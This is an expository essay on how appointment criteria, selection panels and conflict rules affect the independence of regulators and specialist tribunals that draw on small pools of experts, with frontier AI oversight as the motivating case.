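# Appointment criteria and the independence of regulators drawn from small expert pools

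## What do appointment criteria protect, and why does a small pool of experts make them hard to write?

Appointment criteria are the rules that decide who may, must or may not sit on a public body, and in what mix. For a regulator, they are meant to ensure that members understand the business they oversee and are independent of the firms in it and of the politicians who appoint them. A legislature can secure both expertise and independence when many people know the field. When few do, and most of them have worked for, advised or invested in the regulated firms, criteria that secure one make the other harder to secure. Any body that oversees frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) is likely to face this problem. Energy and telecommunications regulators have already faced a milder form of it.

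### Independent regulators and the pressures on them

The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) defines a regulator as an entity authorised by statute to impose obligations, through functions such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for the study, chiefly in energy, communications, transport and water. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012) calls such a body independent when it holds public authority and no elected politician stands above it in the hierarchy. According to the OECD, 87% of energy regulators in OECD countries are independent bodies by law, compared with 50% of air transport regulators.

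Two kinds of institution recur. A multi-member commission is a standing body whose members jointly make rules, enforce them and often decide cases. A specialist tribunal decides individual disputes in one technical field, usually in small panels drawn from a longer list of members.

Governments give up control over regulation partly to limit what they can do later. Someone who builds a power station needs prices that will cover its costs for decades, and a minister who faces an election has reasons to hold prices down. The operator may also lobby for higher prices than its costs justify, as the OECD points out in an example about electricity rates. So the regulator has to withstand pressure from both the government that appoints its members and the firms it regulates. Firms that fail to persuade the regulator can also lobby ministers and members of parliament, who then press it on the firms'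 behalf.

Two kinds of ties make a member easier to pressure. Sectoral ties are financial, professional or personal links to the regulated firms. Political ties are links through party, office or loyalty to people who hold or seek government power. The usual worry about sectoral ties is regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A regulator can also gradually come to serve the minister, which can do as much harm but has no equally common name.

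### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator's formal independence is the independence set out in law, while its actual, or de facto, independence is what shows in its decisions. Appointment criteria are part of formal independence, but their purpose is to promote actual independence, so it matters how closely the two are related.

Evidence on whether formal independence leads to independence in practice is mixed. Gilardi and Maggetti's *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010) compared scores for formal independence with scores for actual independence from politicians at 16 European regulators. It found only a weak positive relationship, which was not statistically significant. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than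 on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. With only 16 cases, however, the margin of error is wide enough to hide a strong effect.

Hanretty and Koop studied a broader set of regulators, covering seven sectors in seventeen Western European countries, with a cruder measure. They couldn't observe political interference directly, so they measured how often an agency's chief executive changed within six months of a change of government, and how long chief executives lasted on average. By this measure, formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence. The strength of the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the actors whose agreement a government needs before it can punish or reward a regulator, also matter. The measure covers only independence from politicians, so an agency head who stays in office through every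 election might still be serving the industry's interests.

Much of the work on formal independence has the same gap. The index that Gilardi and Maggetti describe gives higher scores for long terms, appointment by more than one actor, and limits on dismissal. It has no item for expertise or past employment in the industry. Movement between regulator and industry, the "revolving door", appears only on their separate list of signs of actual independence. A high formal score is therefore weak evidence that members are free of ties to the industry.

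### Four kinds of criterion

Appointment criteria come in four kinds, and most statutes combine several:

- A qualification rule requires stated expertise, training or experience. The European Supervisory Authorities (2023), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, recommend that every member of a national supervisor's board have a university degree.
- An exclusion rule bars people with stated ties. The same authorities recommend that no board member hold a directorship in a firm the supervisor oversees.
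- A composition rule applies to the whole board, as a cap on members from one party or one profession does. French law requires parity between men and women among the six commissioners of the energy regulator.
- A selector rule settles which person or panel draws up the shortlist or makes the appointment. For the Australian Energy Regulator, an independent panel interviews possible nominees and makes a recommendation to the minister.

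A legislature can also attach a criterion to a single seat. In France, the president of one chamber of parliament appoints an energy commissioner for knowledge of data protection, and the president of the other appoints one for knowledge of local energy services. These criteria make those two seats harder to fill but do not restrict the other four.

Recusal and cooling-off periods deal with ties in other ways. A member who is recused withdraws from a particular matter because of a tie to it but stays on the board. Too many recusals can leave a board without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between working for a regulated firm and working for its regulator, or the reverse. For people joining the regulator, it works as a temporary exclusion rule.

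### How the criteria differ from other supports

Appointment criteria determine who can become a member of a regulator, while the other usual safeguards of independence govern what anyone can do to members after they are appointed and what members owe the public.

Fixed terms are the most common safeguard. In the OECD's 2016 survey, 41 of the 48 regulators had boards with fixed terms and clear rules for removal, and the terms were typically longer than the appointing authority's own. Italy's utility regulators replace the whole board every seven years and allow no second term, so no member can try to win reappointment. Protection from removal means a government can dismiss a member only for reasons set out in law. The European Supervisory Authorities would also give members the right to a hearing beforehand and the right to challenge the decision in court.

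A regulator's independence also depends on its funding. Latvia's ministries have controlling stakes in companies that the country's utilities regulator oversees, and the cabinet sets the fee that funds it. During the global financial crisis, the cabinet cut that fee from 0.2% to 0.17%. Finally, a duty to give reasons in public supports independence. Peru's communications regulator, for example, publishes all the comments it receives on a draft decision and explains why it accepted some and dismissed others.

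All of these protect whoever happens to hold the seat. A long term with no risk of dismissal shields an honest commissioner from a vindictive minister, and it shields a captured commissioner from a reforming one just as well. The stronger the protection after appointment, the more depends on the choice at the start. (The reverse also holds. A careful choice is worth little if the minister can sack the person next month.)

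### Why the pool shrinks so fast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people would be willing to take a seat, and a qualification rule leaves 200 of them. The legislature then excludes anyone with ties to the sector. If 10% of the 200 have such ties, the pool shrinks only slightly, to 180, but if 90% do, only 20 people remain.

The number of eligible candidates is N × q × (1 − t), where N is the number of willing people, q is the share of them with the required expertise, and t is the share of those experts who have a barred tie. The result depends on how common ties are among the experts, not among the general public. When people learn a field mainly by working in it, t is high, and the rule against ties excludes many of those who meet the expertise requirement.

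Two kinds of field have a high t. In a young field, universities and government departments have not yet trained many people, so the experts work at the firms that developed the knowledge. In a concentrated field, a handful of firms employ most of the specialists. Concentration also means that regulators who came from industry must withdraw from more cases. A former employee of one of four regulated firms may have to withdraw from a quarter of cases, while a former employee of one of three hundred can still sit on nearly all of them.

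A bar on political ties also excludes some of the remaining 20. A composition rule limits which seats each remaining candidate can fill, so a board that needs an engineer, an economist and a lawyer may find five candidates for one seat and none for another. How many of the eligible candidates would accept the job then depends on pay.

Some evidence suggests that qualified people are scarce even in settled industries. The OECD's *Human resources*, a chapter on its 2021 survey of economic regulators, reports that only 28% could recruit enough well-qualified people for all their posts, while 51% could do so for most posts and 21% could not recruit enough people. Regulators that had difficulty recruiting reported shortages of IT and data science skills more often than shortages of economists, lawyers, engineers or statisticians. More than 60% of the energy and communications regulators that could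 make the comparison paid less than the industries they oversaw.

Many of the staff also come from the industry. At energy regulators 47% had joined from the private sector, and at communications regulators 46% had, while only 8% of staff across all sectors had joined straight from university. These figures describe employees, and a board needs far fewer people, so they can't show how hard board seats are to fill. In the 2016 survey, 64% of the regulators that answered said that finding skilled staff was not a problem, but the question was different, so the two results don't make a trend. Still, the shortage in 2021 was worst in the skills closest to those an AI regulator would need, even among bodies that mainly regulate pipes, cables and railways.

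### How a rule against one pressure can add to the other

People who understand an industry without having worked in it have mostly learned about it in government or at a university. If a statute bars recent industry employment, the remaining experienced candidates will include many officials and former ministerial advisers, whose main credential may be the trust of the people in power. If it bars officials instead, the experienced candidates will come largely from the firms. If it bars both, the remaining candidates will be academics, retired people and perhaps foreigners, and some of the academics will have consulted for the industry or taken its research money.

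Rules on what board members can do after they leave may also affect who joins. Of the regulators in the OECD's 2016 survey, 24 restricted the jobs that former members could take, mostly for one or two years, and only two regulators paid them anything during that time. An engineer in mid-career may not be able to afford those terms. The OECD reports that some boards had come to consist of industry people at the end of their careers and civil servants who could return to their old jobs, and that such civil servants could be more open to pressure from the executive. In effect, a rule meant to keep boards independent of the industry had made seats more attractive to people with political ties. The OECD does not say how many boards were affected, so the size of the effect is unknown.

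It is less clear whether this trade-off is inevitable. Hanretty and Koop quote Martino Maggetti, who argued that "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters", and they suggest that dependence on the regulated firms may strengthen a regulator against politicians. On that view, regulators that are more independent of politicians tend to be less independent of firms. But Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European regulators were considerably insulated from elected politicians and that their senior people were also relatively separate from business, both in their earlier careers and in the jobs they took afterwards. His evidence on relations with business was more mixed in other respects. As far as one can generalise from this, I think a country's regulators can be independent of both politicians and firms when it has enough qualified people outside the firms, and that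 the trade-off arises when it doesn't.

### What official bodies recommend

The joint criteria of the European Supervisory Authorities are the most explicit official attempt to deal with both pressures. They are not binding, but the three authorities can use them to assess national supervisors. They call for legislation that sets out the conditions of appointment, the appointing authority, the selection criteria, pay and term length. Under the criteria, no representative of the industry or the government should sit on the board, though government representatives may do so where the work involves winding up failed banks or guaranteeing deposits. Changes of government should not alter the board's membership.

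The criteria require fairly little expertise of each individual member. Each needs a degree, a good reputation, a clean criminal record and relevant skills. The members must "all together" have thorough knowledge of the financial sector, its law and how to run a large organisation. This is sensible when the pool is small, because a board of seven then needs only a few deep specialists.

The criteria are strict about members' present ties and much looser about past ones. Members may not hold consultancies, directorships or financial interests in supervised firms, or expect any future benefit from them, although the supervisor may let a new member keep existing holdings after assessing the conflict. The supervisor should also prohibit "close relationships" with the industry, the government and lobbyists, but the criteria leave that phrase largely undefined. Members should declare their interests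 publicly and withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict. The section on personal independence does not bar someone who worked in the industry last year. The cooling-off periods it mentions are for people who leave, and even these should be "proportionate, fair and reasonable".

The criteria also include no recommendation about who should select candidates, which is the issue the OECD emphasises most. It considers the nomination, when someone picks the name, more crucial than the formal appointment, which often takes place in the open with a parliamentary hearing. Some regulators told the OECD that nominations by the executive usually happened in private. It suggests independent search panels as a remedy. In the 2016 survey, the executive alone nominated the board or head at 20 regulators, a mixed committee at five, and a panel of outside experts at three.

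Progress since then appears to have been slow. The OECD's overall score for formal safeguards of independence, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* reports that independent panels take part in leadership nominations at 46% of regulators on average across sectors, sometimes alongside a minister. In communications, governments nominate the leaders of 59% of regulators without such a panel.

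## How do specialist tribunals choose their expert members?

Judges or committees of practitioners often draw up the shortlist for specialist tribunals. Governments have given up more control over these appointments than over the heads of regulators, many of whom they still nominate without an outside panel. One reason is that a losing party can ask a higher court to overturn a tribunal's decision on the grounds that a member was biased. Another is that the state is often a party to the case.

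Tribunals can also appoint people whom a regulator would have to turn away. A tie to one large firm would give a commissioner a conflict in much of the commission's work, but a tribunal member with the same tie can sit on every case that doesn't affect that firm. UNCTAD's *Model Law on Competition (2019), revised chapter IX*, a guide from the UN's trade and development body, notes that leaving competition cases to a small group of expert judges may improve decisions but may cost too much where ordinary courts could do the job.

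### The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal

The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears appeals against decisions of the UK's competition authority, and claims for damages against firms that break competition law. The President or another legally qualified chair hears each case with two "ordinary members". The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2011) announced a new group of ordinary members and listed their fields as law, business, accountancy, economics and related subjects.

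Different people choose the lawyers and the experts who sit on the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, appoints the chairs, and appoints the President on the recommendation of the independent Judicial Appointments Commission. A provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Appointment of judges to the Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2015) also lets the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland nominate judges from their own senior courts. The tribunal lists 39 chairs, 30 of whom have judicial titles. The business department appoints the experts, who are called ordinary members. According to the tribunal, one of the department's ministers appointed seven in a single round. The department also appoints the board of the competition authority, whose decisions these members review.

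The statutory requirements are also much stricter for the lawyers. Schedule 2 to the Enterprise Act 2002 requires the President of the Competition Appeal Tribunal to have held a legal qualification for at least seven years and to have appropriate knowledge of competition law. A chair needs five years and knowledge of competition law or another relevant field. The schedule sets no qualifications for ordinary members, so their expertise depends on what the minister looks for. The present list of 34 includes ten professors. One member who joined in 2011 had written extensively on competition policy and served on 12 merger inquiries at a predecessor of the competition authority.

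Most of this work is part-time. In 2008 a chair earned £600 a day, and one new chair also worked as a legal adviser in the House of Commons (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2008). The schedule bars members from sitting in the Commons or the Northern Ireland Assembly and from joining the competition authority's board, but it does not otherwise restrict outside work. A member who advises companies can therefore keep doing so, but must withdraw from any case where the ordinary law on judicial bias requires it.

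Protection from dismissal also differs between chairs and ordinary members. The Lord Chancellor can remove a chair for incapacity or misbehaviour only if a senior judge agrees, and the President only if three do. The business minister can remove an ordinary member on the same grounds without a judge's agreement.

Chairs and ordinary members may serve for no more than eight years, except to finish a case they have started. The limit also reduces the number of eligible candidates. In 2011 the terms of all 17 ordinary members then on the panel ended on the same day.

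### The Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court opened in June 2023 and decides disputes over European patents for the EU member states that have joined it. Its cases can involve technologies as different as gene sequences and radio antennas, so it has technically qualified judges as well as legally qualified ones. The *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013) requires technical judges to have a university degree, proven expertise in a field of technology, and knowledge of the civil law and procedure relevant to patent litigation.

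Patent judges and practitioners have a large say in who becomes a judge of the Unified Patent Court. They sit on an Advisory Committee that lists the most suitable candidates. An Administrative Committee, with one representative from each participating state, then appoints judges from that list "by common accord". The *Statute of the Unified Patent Court* also requires the Administrative Committee to secure the best expertise and a broad geographical balance.

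Appointment by common accord gives every state a veto, which it could use for reasons unrelated to the candidates. Mueller (2026), in *Certain disgruntled member states might leave the UPC system*, describes a post in which a lawyers' association claimed that France, Italy and Belgium had blocked four appointments because of a dispute over how the court distributes cases. The association quickly retracted the post, so it is poor evidence that any state has used its veto this way.

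The Unified Patent Court's technical judges belong to a pool, which must include at least one for each field of technology. The court's presidents assign them to cases by expertise, and the law firm Bird & Bird's guide *What are Technically Qualified Judges at the Unified Patent Court?* describes the match as the best available fit. In most cases before the central division, one technical judge sits with two legal judges. Elsewhere at first instance, three legal judges normally hear the case, and a technical judge joins them if a party or the panel requests it. Most appeals go to three legal judges and two technical ones. Technical judges take a full part in the decision, but a legal judge always presides.

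Legal judges and full-time technical judges at the Unified Patent Court need special permission to take other jobs, except as judges in national courts. Part-time technical judges may do other work if it creates no conflict of interest. In Kluwer IP Law's *'Unfortunate' that rules for judges Unified Patent Court came so late*, the litigator Christof Augenstein argued that most technical judges were always going to also work in private practice or industry, because very few countries already had such judges. One judge whom the court profiles spent five years as a patent examiner and has been a patent attorney in private practice since 1995. He has also been a part-time technical judge in Denmark.

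The Unified Patent Court (UPC) named its judges in October 2022, and a public argument followed. According to Klos (2023), in *Administrative Committee approves final UPC Code of Conduct*, all 43 technical judges came from industry or the legal profession. The main concern was the 35 from the legal profession, who might be advising some of the court's users while judging other users' cases. Managing IP's *Weekly take*, an opinion column, argued that a new court should not put its independence in doubt, even if its part-time judges were incorruptible. Klaus Grabinski, the president of the Court of Appeal, responded in Managing IP's *UPC chief judge signals new guidelines on judicial conflicts* that a code of conduct might include guidance on conflicts.

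The Unified Patent Court (2023) adopted that code about five weeks before it opened. The main rules are these:

- Judges may not represent anyone before the court, in any case. They also may not advise on a pending case, or on one after receiving instructions to prepare it.
- Judges must stay out of a case if they have advised on it, acted for one of the parties, or have a financial interest in it. Family ties to a party or its representative also disqualify them.
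- A party may object on other grounds that would make a reasonable observer doubt the judge's impartiality. Examples include having worked for a party in the past five years, or belonging to a firm that acted for or against a party in the past three.
- A tie to a party's competitor can also count, particularly where interests usually diverge, as they do between makers of original drugs and makers of generic copies.

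Judges have to look for such ties and disclose them when they join a panel. The president of the first-instance or appeal court then decides whether the judge may sit, and gives written reasons. If the judge may sit, the parties learn of the possible conflict and can object or accept it. The code also has a cooling-off period, so former judges may have to wait up to three years, depending on where they sat, before they can represent clients there.

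The ban on representation applies to the judge personally, so the judge's partners can still appear before the court. The partners' clients matter only to whether the judge should withdraw from a particular case. For a judge from a large firm, the three-year rule could cover a great many companies. Litigators quoted in Managing IP's *UPC judge conflicts could lead to ‘ugly’ spats, warn counsel* expected many technical judges to withdraw from early cases.

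Klos reported that the draft code outraged some of the new judges because they thought it would make their judicial role incompatible with their legal practice. A Kluwer Patent Blog contributor (2023), who had earlier worried about part-time judges, found the code clear and strict. He noted that a few technical judges had already declined their appointments, but he didn't know whether the code was the reason.

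Pay may also have been a factor. The court set a rate of €128.59 an hour at first instance, with a normal ceiling of €9,258 for a complex case with a counterclaim. A reader commenting on the post thought this modest by private-practice standards but possibly attractive to national civil servants. If so, strict conflict rules and low pay would together shift the membership towards officials.

Willem Hoyng, who chaired the Advisory Committee, told Klos that the court could cope with resignations. A recent recruitment round for its reserve list had drawn about 150 applicants for technical judge posts who worked for national courts, patent offices and other institutions rather than in private practice. That is a large number for a court with 43 technical judges, and it suggests that the first list relied on practitioners more than necessary. But Hoyng did not say how many of the applicants were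 good enough or whether they covered every technology.

The timing made the dispute worse, because people accepted posts months before they knew what other work they could do. Switzerland had already shown that a patent court could set limits on outside work early. Its Federal Patent Court also uses part-time judges. After the court's first year, Holzer (2013) reported in *Ensuring the Impartiality of Part-time Judges at the Unified Patent Court* that its independence guidelines had proved very useful. Holzer practised at a law firm, so he wrote from the perspective of the court's users.

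### The US Copyright Royalty Judges

American law lets some businesses, such as online radio stations, use recordings without negotiating with each owner if they pay a set royalty. Three Copyright Royalty Judges set many of these rates and settle disputes over who receives the money. The Librarian of Congress appoints the judges after consulting the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The law gives no independent panel a role in the choice.

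The U.S. Copyright Office's *Proceedings by Copyright Royalty Judges*, a chapter of the copyright statute, sets a different qualification for each of the three seats. The chief judge must have at least five years' experience in adjudications, arbitrations or court trials. One of the other judges must have "significant knowledge of copyright law", and the other must have significant knowledge of economics. All three must also be attorneys with at least seven years' legal experience. Even an eminent economist who is not an attorney is therefore ineligible for the economics seat, which limits the pool to the few people who have trained or worked seriously in both law and economics.

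Copyright Royalty Judges serve full time for renewable six-year terms. They must be free of financial conflicts of interest and may not take on duties that conflict with their work. They don't need the patent court's detailed rules on clients because they have no private practice. The statute gives them full independence in setting rates and forbids performance appraisals, except in connection with discipline. However, the Register of Copyrights can give binding answers on new questions of copyright law and correct legal errors in the judges' decisions.

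There is no larger pool of judges from which to form a panel, so one judge's departure can disrupt a case. The Copyright Royalty Board (2026) had to schedule extra closing arguments in a proceeding on online music rates because a new interim chief judge, Trevor Jefferson, joined after the original arguments. The Librarian of Congress chose another interim chief judge, Christina Shifton, after a retirement (Copyright Royalty Board, *Recent Announcements*).

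Relying on a single selector leaves a tribunal exposed if that person's authority is disputed. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, and named a Justice Department official, Todd Blanche, as Librarian. Bloomberg Government's *Perlmutter to Appeal Failed Bid To Regain Copyright Office Post* (2025) reports that she challenged both actions as illegal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused a government request that would have removed her while the case continued, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). For more than a year, the parties to royalty cases could not be sure who had the legal power to choose their judges. The Librarian can also dismiss sitting judges at will, because a federal appeals court struck down the statutory limits on their removal in *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System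 v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012).

### India's fight over the selection committee

India has specialist tribunals for company law, tax, the environment and other subjects. Many panels combine a judicial member, usually a former judge or an experienced lawyer, with a technical member who knows the field. Members generally serve full time. The government is a party to many of the cases, and for years it has argued with the Supreme Court over who should control appointments.

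In *Union of India v. R. Gandhi* (2010), the court considered a planned company law tribunal. It objected to a definition of technical member broad enough to include officials who had dealt with company law only incidentally. It also rejected a selection committee dominated by government secretaries, the senior civil servants who run ministries. The court instead required a committee of two judges and two secretaries, with a casting vote for the Chief Justice of India or their nominee. It also barred technical members from outnumbering judicial members on any panel.

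Parliament passed a new company law that gave officials three of the five seats on the committee, and the court struck that provision down in 2015. In 2019, in *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank*, it struck down rules giving the executive control over appointments to many tribunals. A year later, in a case brought by the Madras Bar Association, a lawyers' body that has led much of this litigation, the court again required a judge with a casting vote. It also said the committee should recommend one name for each vacancy and members should serve for five years.

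By 2021 the government had largely given way on who sat on the committee, so it changed other parts of the process. An ordinance that year kept the judge's casting vote but required the committee to submit two names for each post, which left the final choice to ministers. It also set a minimum age of 50 and a term of four years. The age limit excluded successful lawyers in their forties, and older ones would have to give up their practices for a short appointment. Retired judges and officials would find those terms much easier to accept.

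The court struck down these provisions in July 2021 by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Hemant Gupta, thought such conditions were for the legislature to decide. Parliament put the same provisions into the Tribunals Reforms Act the next month. In November 2025, in another *Madras Bar Association* judgment, the court struck them down again. It held that Parliament could not reverse a ruling by re-enacting the provisions without fixing their defects, and gave the government four months to establish a National Tribunals Commission to oversee appointments and administration.

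The government's argument has some force. Ministers, unlike judges, answer to voters for the people they appoint. Judges also have an interest in these appointments, since many tribunal seats go to retired judges. Still, the state had been trying to choose the people who would hear cases against it. The dispute also shows that a majority on the selection committee gives little control over appointments if someone else can choose between the names it submits or make the job unattractive to everyone but officials.

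### Investment arbitration as a warning

Many treaties let foreign investors bring claims against the state in which they have invested, and a panel of three arbitrators usually decides these claims. The investor chooses one, the state chooses another, and the two sides or an outside institution choose the third. The convention that created the World Bank's arbitration centre requires arbitrators to have high moral character, recognised competence in law, commerce, industry or finance, and independent judgment. It provides for a list of candidates, but the parties may choose people not on it. Those criteria do not stop an arbitrator from working as a lawyer in other investment cases.

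Many investment arbitrators also act as lawyers in other cases, a practice known as double hatting. Langford, Behn and Lie (2017) measured it in *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*. They built a database of 1,039 cases and the 3,910 people known to have taken part in them as arbitrators, lawyers, expert witnesses or tribunal secretaries. They mapped the connections between these people and scored individuals on how far they held different roles at the same time. A small but significant group scored highly year after year. In nearly half of the cases, at least one arbitrator was acting as a lawyer in another case at the time.

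The usual test for conflicts of interest looks for ties to the parties, so it can miss conflicts that arise when an arbitrator also works as counsel in other cases. Suppose an arbitrator has to interpret a treaty clause that protects investors from unfair treatment, and in another case represents an investor who relies on an almost identical clause. A broad reading in the first case would give the client a useful precedent, even if the two cases have no company or government in common. Because the parties choose the arbitrators, an arbitrator may also want to please the law firms that could offer the next appointment. Langford and his co-authors' figures show how often the roles overlap, but can't show whether the overlap changed any decision.

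In 2023 UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law, adopted a code of conduct for these arbitrators. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a serving arbitrator may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in another case that involves the same government measure, the same or related parties, or the same provisions of the same treaty. The restriction continues for three years after the arbitration ends if the other case involves the same measure or the same or related parties, and for one year if it involves only the same treaty provisions.

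This restriction is much weaker than the patent court's ban. An arbitrator can still represent a client under a different treaty with nearly identical wording, and the code applies only where a treaty or the parties adopt it. Defenders of a partial restriction argue that newcomers can't live on occasional appointments, so a complete ban would leave the work to people who are already established or have retired.

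### The case for and against part-time experts

Most of these systems draw small panels from a long list of members. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can draw on 73 chairs and ordinary members for a panel of three, so it can replace a member who has a conflict. A long list lets a tribunal handle most conflicts case by case, with few outright bans. The Copyright Royalty Judges have no list, so their statute makes the posts full-time and rules out financial conflicts from the start.

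Judges often lead the selection, though less often for experts than for lawyers. They sit on the patent court's Advisory Committee, and in India they have a casting vote on appointments, but a minister chooses the Competition Appeal Tribunal's economists. A biased expert can do less damage on the patent court's and India's panels, where the experts cannot outvote the lawyers, than on the Competition Appeal Tribunal's, where the two experts can outvote the chair.

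Critics object that part-time experts judge their own colleagues and clients. A patent attorney may hear a case in which one side is a company her firm hopes to win as a client and the other is represented by a lawyer she knows from earlier cases. Disclosure reveals existing clients but not hopes of future work. A party who learns of a connection may also hesitate to object because doing so could annoy a judge who might stay on the case. In a narrow field, a ruling on one firm's technology can affect many other firms, including the judge's clients.

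The argument against full-time posts is that the experts who hold them lose touch with their field. When an engineer leaves industry to become a judge, their knowledge may be out of date within a few years if the technology changes quickly. Some specialties also produce too few cases to occupy a full-time judge. The patent court needs at least one technical judge for every field, and paying them all full-time salaries would be wasteful when some would have little work.

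The strength of this reply depends on the expert's role. The American royalty judges hear economists whom the parties bring as witnesses, so the judge in the economics seat mainly has to recognise a bad argument, a skill that goes out of date slowly. A technical judge deciding what a skilled engineer would have found obvious at a given date needs closer knowledge of the field, though that date may be many years in the past. In both cases the parties can supply recent facts. An expert's current practice matters most when a tribunal has to notice something that neither side has an interest in pointing out.

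Tribunals can also find members who have fairly recent knowledge but no current clients. Hoyng's applicants from patent offices and courts were one source, although an official may hesitate to criticise the office that employs him. According to the reader who commented on the Kluwer post, the Netherlands lets people who have represented clients in patent cases become technical judges only after they retire from active practice. The reader believed that the Dutch added this condition later because the earlier arrangement had caused problems.

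## How do multi-member commissions choose their members?

Federal law requires only that the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, be American citizens and that no more than three belong to one party. They need no technical background, whereas a technical judge of the Unified Patent Court must have a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology.

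Several other American commissions have no expertise requirement either. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator who later became an energy company executive, lists seven in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets. The FTC's founding provision, the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, covers terms, party membership, outside work and removal, but not expertise.

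Members of these commissions have still tended to know their fields. Kelliher writes that presidents usually nominated respected people with relevant experience, and the Senate must confirm each nominee. Commissioners also have specialists to advise them. The NRC has about 3,000 employees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*. But presidents chose experienced commissioners by custom, and a president can abandon that custom without breaking the law.

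The statutes are more explicit about ties to industry, though mainly current ones. Members of the FTC and the NRC may not hold any other job. *15 USC 78d* applies the same rule to the SEC and forbids its members to take part in stock-market operations. The law on the old Federal Power Commission, still in the U.S. Code, excluded anyone who worked for a power company or owned its stocks or bonds. None of these provisions bars someone who left a regulated firm a month earlier, although general federal ethics rules can require that person to withdraw from matters involving the former employer.

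### What a party limit covers

These commissions share a composition rule, usually a limit of three members from one party on a board of five, but its wording varies. The FTC's statute limits how many commissioners may "be members of the same political party", which seems to apply at all times. The NRC's statute governs the President's appointments, so a member who changed party afterwards would not put the commission in breach. Kelliher considers the difference unimportant because he thinks party membership matters only at nomination. Under the SEC's statute, the President should also alternate between parties when appointing members, "as nearly as may be practicable".

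All of these rules set a maximum for any one party and no minimum for the others. The statutes don't mention Republicans or Democrats, although people often speak of Republican and Democratic seats. The President can give the remaining two seats to independents or to members of a small party. An FTC chart of past commissioners (2018) includes independents and a Progressive. Kelliher describes a "midnight conversion", in which a lifelong party member becomes an independent shortly before nomination. A president could use such conversions to fill all five seats with allies.

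Leaving seats empty is even easier, because nothing obliges the President to nominate anyone. A board can therefore consist of three members from the President's party and two vacancies. The NRC needs three members for a quorum, so such a board could still operate. Some commissions can operate with even fewer members. Kelliher notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has five seats, had operated with a single member for more than a year.

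Two-party boards have depended on bargaining between the President and the Senate. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms* describes a common arrangement in which the White House nominates a Democrat and a Republican as a pair. Whether party balance changes decisions and whether it is still lawful are separate questions. Even perfect compliance with a party limit would not show whether members understand the industry.

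### Boards that reserve seats for experts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has five members. The U.S. Code's *General organization* requires at least three of them to have technical qualifications, professional standing and demonstrated knowledge in accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, transport safety or transport regulation. Transport regulation is broad enough to include a lawyer who has spent a career on airline rules. The other two seats have no such requirement. No more than three of the five members may belong to the same political party.

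Together, the two rules can make one seat much harder to fill than the rest. Suppose the board has a vacancy, only two of the four sitting members are technical appointees, and three of the four belong to the President's party. The new member must then be a technical expert from outside that party. If 60 qualified people would take the job and half of them support the President's party, the President has only 30 to choose from and may not want any of them.

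Congress restricted ties more narrowly for the special boards of inquiry that the NTSB can set up after an air accident. Each board has one NTSB member and two members of the public appointed by the President. The public members need suitable training and experience, and they may not have a financial interest in an aviation company involved in that accident. An engineer with shares in one airline can therefore investigate another airline's crash. Because the bar applies only to the case in hand, most of the pool remains available, as with the tribunals' part-time experts.

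A few boards consist entirely of experts. *Establishment*, the U.S. Code provision on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, requires all five members to be "respected experts" in nuclear safety. They may not work for the Department of Energy, whose sites they review, or have a significant financial relationship with it. American law therefore requires more expertise of the people who advise on the safety of nuclear weapons sites than of those who license power stations. Congress may prefer to give the President a freer choice when a body makes binding rules, whereas the NTSB and the defence board mainly investigate and recommend. This is a guess based on a handful of statutes, and the body that oversees auditors doesn't fit it.

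### The auditors' regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after fraud at Enron and WorldCom showed that the accounting profession had failed to police itself. The board sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, and the SEC appoints its members.

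The U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* and the section after it set out the board's powers and membership. All five members must understand company disclosures and auditors' duties. Two members, "and only 2", must be or have been certified public accountants, which ensures that someone on the board knows the profession from inside but accountants can't outvote the other members. Because the rule also counts people who have left the profession, a professor who qualified as an accountant 30 years ago and never audited a company would fill one of the two places.

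If one of the accountants chairs the board, that person must not have practised in the five years before joining. The other accountant can come straight from an audit firm. All members serve full time and may not receive money from an accounting firm, except for fixed retirement payments. Many retired partners would otherwise have to give up their pensions to serve. The exception means that a member can depend on a regulated firm for part of their income, although the amount doesn't rise if the firm does well.

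These rules allowed the SEC (2026) to appoint the board's present chair, Demetrios Logothetis, in January 2026. He had retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms, so he easily met the five-year requirement. The other new members included Kyle Hauptman, the head of the credit union regulator, and an economist who had run the federal housing finance regulator. Hauptman did not take his seat until August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

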